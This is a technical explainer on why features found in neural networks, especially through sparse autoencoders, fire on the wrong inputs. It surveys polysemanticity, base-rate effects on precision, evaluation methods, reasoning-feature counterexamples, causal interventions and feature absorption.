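# Why trained neural networks keep internal features that fire on the wrong inputs

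## What a feature is, and what it means for one to fire wrongly

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers that connect one layer to the next, until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to correct, but nobody decides in advance what the activations should stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, have found that some activations track recognisable things, such as Arabic text, strings of DNA or the faces of cats. An internal quantity that does this is a feature. Many features also fire, or become active, on inputs that lack the thing they usually track, and such an activation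 is a misfire. Anyone who hopes to use features to monitor a model or change its behaviour has to know how often misfires happen and why.

### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

The smallest candidate for a feature is a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The classic function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias therefore sets a threshold. With a bias of −2, the neuron outputs zero until the weighted inputs add up to more than 2. A feature fires when its value is above zero, or above some higher threshold that the researcher states. Newer language models often use smoother or gated functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

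Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers (see Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

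A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. The direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and it can be present to a greater or lesser degree. If $h$ is the list of activations and $\phi$ is the direction, scaled to length one, then the dot product $\phi \cdot h = \phi_1 h_1 + \dots + \phi_d h_d$ measures how much of the pattern is present. A neuron is the special case in which the pattern has a single non-zero entry. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), where the ReLU acts on every neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such operation, so a feature in it can point in any direction. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite successful experiments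 that support it, list counterexamples, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds four meanings of "feature" in use: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a worse confusion, in which the word refers both to something inside the network and to something in the input. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. For example, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content a curve in a photograph. Misfires exist because the vehicle can be active when the content is absent.

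### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons often make poor features because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to explain the 307,000 neurons of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

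The usual response is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a value $f_i$ for every feature in the dictionary, with a ReLU that sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy and, in the standard version, penalises the total of the $f_i$, so that only a handful are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 features.

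A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore imitate the layer's computation, while an SAE's features describe a state of the model. "The feature fires" means that a unit in the SAE or transcoder is above zero. It takes separate evidence to show that the original model contains anything corresponding to that unit.

### Wrong by which standard

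Precision and recall measure how well a feature's firings match a property. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs with the property on which the feature fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes both by treating each SAE feature as a yes-or-no classifier. It can do this exactly, since it generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features and therefore has the correct answers. For a real language model, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so researchers have to define "correct" some other way.

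The standard for a wrong firing usually comes from a label. A person or another language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, and every firing outside that description counts as a misfire. The number of misfires therefore depends on how the description is worded. For example, Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Its firings on Urdu are all errors if the label is "Arabic language", but none are if the label is "Arabic script".

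Another standard is the feature's role in the model, meaning how later computation uses it. This feature raises the probability of tokens that make up Arabic characters. Urdu uses those characters, so by this standard the feature fires correctly on Urdu text, regardless of its label.

The remaining standard is the training loss, which for a language model measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The same feature does less well by this standard. Bricken and colleagues ablated it by setting its value to zero, then ran the rest of the model. On a short passage of Arabic script, predictions of the Arabic tokens became worse, but the prediction of a full stop became better. The feature had been raising the probability of Arabic characters where the sentence was about to end. Its firing there was right by the label and consistent with its role, but it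 increased the loss on the full stop.

Philosophers encountered this difficulty long before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a horse is in view, and sometimes when a cow is in view on a dark night. We could say that the state means "horse" and is wrong about the cow, or that it means "horse or cow in the dark" and is never wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts it among the problems any theory of representation must solve. A list of the inputs that trigger a feature can't settle which meaning is right, because the broader meaning is defined to fit everything on the list.

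A state's function in the larger system can help us judge whether it fired wrongly. Harding proposed in 2023 that for a network to represent a property, it must, among other things, use the information to perform its task, and its activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The reasoning is that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement about error on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. For misfires, the use requirement matters more. If nothing downstream uses a firing, we can't judge it by its role and have to rely on the feature's label.

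### Five causes of an apparent misfire

A researcher may find that many of the inputs on which a feature fires lack the property it is labelled with. At least five situations can produce this result.

A true misfire occurs when the network's own signal is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose task requires it to register, as an intermediate step, whether two faces show the same expression. The network nearly always does this correctly, but for some pair of different expressions, the relevant internal state takes the value for "same". This error helps explain why the network then gives the wrong answer.

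The unit may instead be polysemantic, like the neuron for cats and cars. Anyone who labels it "cat" will record thousands of misfires on cars, although it routinely responds to them. Cats and cars might share some property that the neuron detects. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses sleekness as an example and describes how to test for it, by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and checking whether they include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers who ran experiments of this sort found only cats and cars.

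If the snakes had turned up, the fault would have been in the human label. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises when the system gets warmer, so "temperature" looks like the right label, but it also rises when two gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic, although it tracks only entropy. Labels can also be too broad, naming a whole topic when the feature fires on only some of its written forms. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested machine-written labels such as "political leaders" and "diseases and conditions", and found that features with such labels can fail to fire on the same content in another language or script. They missed it far more often in Serbian.

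An artefact of the tool can produce the same list even when the network has no fault. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built toy data from features at right angles to one another, so that they could not interfere, and showed that an SAE still learns incorrect features when it is set to allow the wrong number to be active at once. When such a feature fires, it fires in the SAE, and the model under study may contain no matching signal.

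The last case is the shortcut, in which the network misuses a feature that fires correctly. For example, an image classifier might have a feature that always fires on grass and nothing else. Cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass, so training has tied this feature to the output "cow". When the classifier is given a photograph of an empty meadow, the feature fires correctly, but the classifier outputs "cow". A researcher who named the feature after its effect on the output would call it a cow feature and record the meadow as a misfire.

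The right fix depends on which of these problems is present. A better description fixes a wrong label, and a better-trained SAE fixes an artefact, without changing the network. True misfires and shortcuts are in the network's own weights. A polysemantic neuron is harder to place, because it may be harmless to a model whose later layers combine it with other neurons, but useless to a person who reads it alone.

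### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity describes what a unit responds to. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, is one explanation for it. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A network could store ten features in a hundred neurons and still place each feature along a direction that runs through many neurons. Every neuron would then look mixed, but rotating the axes would separate the features completely, which no rotation can do under superposition.

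Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons by accident. They had hoped to train models without superposition, and even allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise must assign equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This advantage depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models use and can disappear under squared error.

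Researchers do not know how much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in these models remains a hypothesis, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The Alignment Forum post argues for distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition, but still says superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of what researchers see. It also acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

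### Why rare properties make most firings wrong

Even a very accurate feature can have low precision if its concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 tokens, and its feature fires on every instance but also on 1 in 1,000 of the other tokens. In a million tokens, the feature fires correctly 100 times and wrongly about 1,000 times, so its precision is about 100 out of 1,100, or 9%.

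In general, if the property has frequency $p$, the feature has recall $r$, and it misfires on a share $q$ of the inputs without the property, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}.$$

When $p$ is small, precision depends mainly on the size of $q$ relative to $p$. In this example, the misfire rate would have to drop to 1 in 10,000 for half of the firings to be correct, and to about 1 in a million for 99% to be correct. If the concept occurred in every tenth token, the original feature would have a precision of 99%. Even a precision of 9% is useful, because a firing raises the probability that the concept is present from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, roughly a 900-fold increase.

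Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature fires. The feature therefore misfires on at most about 3 in 10,000 of the tokens in other scripts, a rate it would reach only if it fired on every Arabic token. It doesn't, since other features cover the prefix "al-", for instance. With the same error rate and full recall, a feature for something that occurs in 1 of 10,000 tokens would be right only a quarter of the times it fired. Bricken and colleagues say they picked the Arabic-script feature partly because a script is easy to check by computer, so we can't infer the average feature's accuracy from it.

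The 81% is an overall figure, and the share varies widely with how strongly the feature fires. When the feature is barely active, 25% of its firings fall on Arabic script, compared with 98% above an activation of 5. A higher threshold would remove nearly all the misfires, but also some weak, correct firings. Weak firings also matter less to the output, because in this one-layer model a feature's effect on the predictions grows roughly in proportion to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its size, most of the total fell on Arabic script.

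## How misfires are found and counted

A count of the Arabic-script feature's misfires depends on whether the researcher includes its weak firings and on who decides what counts as Arabic. The count also doesn't show whether the misfires affect the model. Researchers therefore sample a feature's weak firings as well as its strong ones, check them against a label that does not come from the feature, construct inputs that should make it misfire, and change its value to see what the model does differently.

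### Weak firings as well as strong ones

The quickest way to label a feature is to read the inputs that activate it most, but this hides misfires. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing in their top examples but respond to several things at weaker activations. For their evaluation, they divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One team member, working blind, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons for how well they fitted a single explanation. The median interval of an SAE feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it.

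Even among the SAE features, weak activation intervals fitted the explanation less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the correct one, which would show mostly at low activations. If so, some weak misfires come from the SAE rather than the model.

Drawing test inputs at random from ordinary text fails for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 1 token in 10,000. A random sample of 500 tokens has a 95% chance of containing neither. Someone who has labelled the feature "Socrates" will then correctly predict that it never fires in the sample, and will get a perfect score without discovering that it also fires on Los Angeles. For features that fire on almost everything, the sample contains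 no inputs on which they don't fire, so there is nothing to contrast with a false positive.

Zhang and Wang give a language model the feature's description and three inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ask it to put them in order. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the average accuracy was 64.1% for most features and 61.8% for the dominant ones, the quarter that contribute most to the total activation. A vague description or a poor judgement by the language model can also produce a wrong order, so these results don't mean that nearly four in ten firings are wrong.

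The gap between dominant and other features is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, Zhang and Wang again found that dominant features were more likely to fire on more than one concept. They knew the true concepts in this data, so they did not need a language model as a judge. Dominant features are also the ones researchers see most often when tracing how a model reached an output.

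Checking only whether a feature fires can miss differences in how strongly it fires. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct description with one that swapped the strong and middle activations. The correct description did better all 80 times on the ranking test, but at most 22 times on any yes-or-no test.

### Precision against an independent label

To measure precision, a researcher needs a label that owes nothing to the feature. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues built one from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and reserves known blocks for the script. For each string $s$ they estimated

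$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the training text at large. They then set out five claims to establish. The feature should fire almost only on the script, which they call specificity and which amounts to precision. It should fire on most of the script, which they call sensitivity and which amounts to recall. Its effect on the output should make sense, it should not simply be a neuron under another name, and a similar feature should turn up in a second model trained from a different random start.

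Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated with the label at 0.74. It consistently missed the prefix "al-", which another feature covers, and parts of characters. The tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while a different feature fires on the first. Measuring this feature alone therefore understates how much of the script the dictionary covers.

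No single neuron matched the feature. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second model had a matching feature, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's and which was more precise at low activations. At least some of the weak misfires therefore seem to be accidents of a particular training run, of either the model or its SAE, rather than something the task requires.

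The same procedure also exposed bad labels. The DNA label accepted strings made up of the letters A, T, C and G. When Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples where the feature and label disagreed, nearly all were DNA that the label had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. For base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, the correlation was only 0.38. They attribute this mainly to the label also covering hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

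Most properties can't be checked against a Unicode block, so researchers rely on descriptions written by a language model, which are often the weakest part of the measurement. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes as instructions for web development. Text written to match this description did not activate the feature, which responded to something much narrower, code in the programming language Dart. Anyone relying on the catalogue's description would have concluded that the feature misses almost everything it is supposed to detect.

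*SAGE* (2025) attributes such errors to generating a description in one pass without testing it, which also overlooks features with several triggers. It instead uses an agent, a language model that proposes several explanations, tests them on the SAE and revises them. *FADE* (2025) compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that descriptions fit the larger SAE's features no better, perhaps because finer distinctions are harder to put into words.

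### Inputs that a feature misses

A feature can have high precision and still miss most of the cases it should catch. If a feature for harmful requests never fires on a harmless request but also fails to fire on half of the harmful ones, its failure to fire is poor evidence that a request is safe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often a feature fires when it should, without relying on a written description of the feature. They collected 15 passages on which a feature fires, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them, and counted how often the feature fired on the new ones. When they included automatic descriptions in the prompt in early trials, the new passages activated the feature less often, and some of the descriptions seemed too general.

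On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, SAEs with 65,000 features had an average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94. For SAEs with a million features, it was between 0.85 and 0.87. Some features did much worse than these averages. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, yet 82 of these fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. One known cause is that a narrower feature fires instead, similar to the gap at "al-". For example, a feature for mathematics can fail to fire on algebra because a narrower algebra feature does.

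The new passages may have lacked the property. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators an unlabeled mix of real and generated passages. The annotators judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

A more serious limit is that the test excludes many features. It leaves out those with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that stop firing when the passage is shortened to about 20 tokens. These rules removed 51% of features at the smallest dictionary size and 79% at the largest. The scores therefore cover common features with nearby triggers but not rare ones, for which even a tiny misfire rate greatly lowers precision.

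### Counterexamples and the search for reasoning features

In natural text, a property and its usual signs may always occur together. A researcher can separate them by building a counterexample, an input that has the signs but not the property, or the reverse. Meaningless inputs such as noise are an extreme case, but ordinary sentences are the most informative counterexamples for abstract properties.

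Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this to features for reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Several groups had looked for SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text, and called them reasoning features. But a chain of thought also has a distinctive style, with many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detected only these words would pass the comparison.

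Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not fire on non-reasoning text merely because the text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays stable under a paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the logic.

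They found candidates by the usual comparison, which addresses only the first criterion. The reasoning texts came from a set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and from a set of general questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of their common spread:

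$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Each configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking measure) contributed its top 100 features as candidates. In the main experiments, the average $d$ of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large difference by the usual conventions, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

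For the two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so the small overlap was already a sign that style played a part.

#### Inserting a few tokens

The second test takes non-reasoning text and inserts tokens that strongly activate the candidate feature. In the simplest version, Ma and colleagues put three of these tokens into a 64-token piece of text, either at the front, spread throughout, or in place of other words. In other versions, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 altered pieces with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the method that raised its activation most. The totals below add up their counts for the 14 main configurations.

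| Rise in activation after insertion | Cohen's $d$ | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations and report that insertion activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the 14 main ones. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%. A candidate counts as activated if its average activation rises measurably, even if it was already on. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered piece beat a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. The rows for large and medium effects are therefore the stronger evidence, and they vary by model. In the two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of candidates showed a large rise.

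Ma and colleagues also report the raw activation values for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The average was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with three tokens inserted, and 558 on real reasoning, so the insertion closed nearly the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which closes only about a third of it. A minority of very active features pulls up the averages, and for the typical candidate in this layer, the inserted tokens accounted for only part of the response.

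#### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then tested the remaining features, which had not responded to inserted tokens. They took up to 20 from each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's strongest tokens and several texts that activated it. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of test case. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis, which counted as a false positive if its activation reached half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had strongly activated the feature, which counted as a false negative if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum. This continued for up to ten rounds, stopping early if Gemini had produced three valid cases of each kind.

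The main experiments tested 248 features with this procedure, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 117 features tested from three other models qualified either.

The cases show what the features were responding to. One feature fired on sentences that open with a purpose and continue with "first", "then" and "must", including advice to tourists about crossing a jungle to reach a ruined temple. Another responded to "separately" and "individually" in a list of steps, and fired on instructions for packing china. A third responded to a first-person style with many adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It fired on an account of stocking a break room with coffee, but did not fire on a subtraction problem about stickers once the solution no longer used "I".

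These cases refute the claim that the feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. Gemini was searching for failures and stopped after finding three, so a feature could fail this test and still have high precision on the text that a model normally processes. Estimating that precision would require a random sample of such text, labeled independently.

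Some of the cases are also open to dispute. Advice on crossing a mountain pass relates means to ends, which some would call reasoning. A few of the paraphrases remove the deliberation along with the style. One turned a passage about working out which areas of AI research are most active into a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature that tracked deliberation should not fire on it. The sticker problem is a clearer case because its paraphrase keeps the calculation.

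Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. Their tests do not rule out features that respond both to a verbal cue and to some aspect of reasoning. They also do not rule out information about reasoning that is spread over many features, or stored in a form no single direction can capture. The paper includes a theorem on why sparse dictionaries would favour the cue over the reasoning.

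### Changing a feature's value

All these tests concern the inputs on which a feature fires. To find out whether a firing matters, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the model. If ablating the feature raises the loss, the feature was helping. Researchers can also use the change in loss to score individual connections between features.

Removing a feature can show that an apparent misfire was helping the model. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature fires on the characters `'-` in the string `5'-TCT`. These characters are not DNA, so this counts as a misfire under the feature's label. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed. Biologists write `5'-` to mark the start of a sequence, and the feature was helping the model predict that one would follow.

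Steering raises a feature's value to see how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues fixed the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, to see whether Arabic would appear. Across their features, the generated text matched the interpretation. This shows what a feature can do at full strength, but it is weak evidence about ordinary misfires, where the activation is small and many other features push the output elsewhere.

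Steering is least informative for abstract properties. Amplifying a feature that detects only the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and the model may then recheck its work. Its answers could improve even though the feature doesn't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore treat their own steering experiment as a side check. They added three top candidate features, one at a time, to Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with them.

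They describe these changes as minimal or harmful, but two of the drops on GPQA are large. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that falls to 13.6% has probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. Damage that general is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

### Predicting an error without causing it

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features that tend to be active when a model answers wrongly also cause the wrong answers. It uses multiple-choice questions, where the model's preference is easy to measure. The main quantity is the margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. A feature contributes to an error if it lowers the margin.

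One study used eight sets of questions and two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Simple classifiers that used SAE features from the end of the prompt told wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing would give 0.5.

Such a prediction needs no causal link. Suppose a model is bad at medical questions. A feature that fires on the names of drugs will be active before many wrong answers, and a classifier can make use of that. The feature may still do nothing to favour the wrong option. Its direct effect on the margin is

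$$a\; d \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $a$ is its activation, $d$ its direction, and $u_{\text{correct}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ the directions that raise the scores of the two letters. If the firing adds 0.4 to both scores, the margin doesn't move. The feature has fired correctly, it predicts the error, and the error would have happened without it. It could also track the model's uncertainty, the topic or the layout of the options.

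Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore screened out features that depended strongly on the prompt's format, the letter of the correct option, the order of the options or the properties of the text. Of 81,304 candidates that did not require knowing the right answer in advance, 2,205 passed this screen and the other entry requirements. The researchers ranked these by predictive evidence and then by the formula above, and chose 55 to intervene on. The formula covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, but later layers can also use the feature, so they then changed the features one at a time. They set each feature to zero, set it to its average or raised it, in each case on the prompts where it was most active.

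When the researchers edited the text of the question or the options, the chosen features had more influence than randomly chosen active features. The chosen features moved the margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, against 0.146 for the random ones, and corrected 0.189% of the model's wrong answers, against 0.058%. But in 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt, whereas a feature that caused errors should push the same way each time.

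The audit changed only one feature per intervention, so it could miss a cause spread over many features. One of its comparisons suggests that the predictive signal, at least, is widely spread. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that selects 100 SAE features to detect a model's false statements. Their adapted classifier reached an AUROC of 0.775, while classifiers built on 100 random active features reached 0.761. Because random sets of features predict errors about as well as the selected set, being among the best predictors is weak evidence that a feature causes errors.

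The HalluSAE features also failed the screen for format and topic in 95.5% of cases. That figure should be interpreted with some care because the screen ranks features against one another, so a fifth of them always exceed the threshold on each of its four measures. The interventions are more direct evidence. Changing a HalluSAE feature at the end of the prompt moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as changing a random feature. In 3,650 such interventions, five wrong answers became right and nine right answers became wrong.

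## Misfires produced by the measuring tool

Most of the tests described so far read values from an SAE, not from the model itself. When an SAE feature fires on the wrong input, the error may be in the model's activations, or the SAE may have described correct activations poorly. The second possibility is hard to rule out because SAE training doesn't check whether the SAE's features match the model's own.

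### What an SAE's training rewards

Let $\hat{x}$ be the copy of the activations $x$ that an SAE builds from its feature values $f_i$. A standard SAE minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

averaged over the training text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few feature values, setting the rest to zero.

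A dictionary is trained to reconstruct the model's activations while keeping its own total activation small, and neither objective measures what the features mean. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the one with the smaller total activation, even if the other contains the directions the model uses.

### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues, who failed to find a genuine reasoning feature in their tests, also offer a theorem on why an SAE might not contain one. They describe the activations on a piece of reasoning as

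$$h = \alpha v_1 + \beta g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, has an average squared length of one, and is spread evenly over $n$ other directions, all at right angles to one another and to $v_1$.

The SAE in this model has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for every direction, so any loss of information comes from the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each feature depends only on how much of $h$ lies along its direction. The penalty shrinks that amount by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that to begin with. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part loses it along each of $n$ directions, where its typical size is only $\beta/\sqrt{n}$.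 The theorem states that the expected squared length of what survives of the varied part is at most

$$\beta^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2\beta}.$$

If the cue and the varied part are equally strong ($\alpha = \beta = 1$) and $\lambda/2$ is 0.1, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length. The varied part keeps about 42% if spread over 25 directions, 15% over 100, and 0.04% over 900.

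A researcher who compares how this SAE's features fire on reasoning and on other text will find the cue feature and may label it "reasoning". When the feature fires on "wait for the bus", the researcher records a misfire, even though the feature has correctly detected the cue. The model's activations on real reasoning still contain the varied part that the SAE discarded.

The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every piece of reasoning also shared a component for reasoning itself, the penalty would keep that component as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread over many directions, but not whether real models spread it that way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it does not cover how training selects the dictionary.

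### Absorption

The sparsity penalty also causes errors when one property implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a good dictionary would activate two features on it, one for the word and one for its first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that an SAE can avoid the second activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature then stays silent on that word, which the paper calls feature absorption.

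They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let $p_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that both properties are present, $p_{\text{general}}$ the probability that the general one occurs alone, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The copy is perfect for every $\delta$, while the expected total activation of the two features is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general}}.$$

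In the toy data, the general property occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption reduces the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the specific feature's direction to grow longer as it absorbs the general feature's direction. Many SAEs instead keep every direction at length one. The specific feature must then fire 1.41 times as strongly, so absorption still reduces the total, but only to 0.27.

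The same thing happened with "short" in a real SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. One feature had an F1 score of 0.81 for detecting tokens that start with S (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It did not fire on "short", although a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with correct labels, detected the S. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

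Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the S component from that feature's direction before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. The model had encoded the S in "short" and used it, so the error came from the SAE, whose "starts with S" feature did not fire.

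Absorption mainly causes missed cases, the opposite of misfires, but it also weakens some correct firings. In a version of the toy data where the general property varied in strength, the SAE feature for that property fired at 1.00 when the property occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific property was also present. When both were present and the general signal was a quarter weaker, the feature did not fire. A researcher who raises the threshold to remove misfires would also remove correct firings that are weak only because of absorption.

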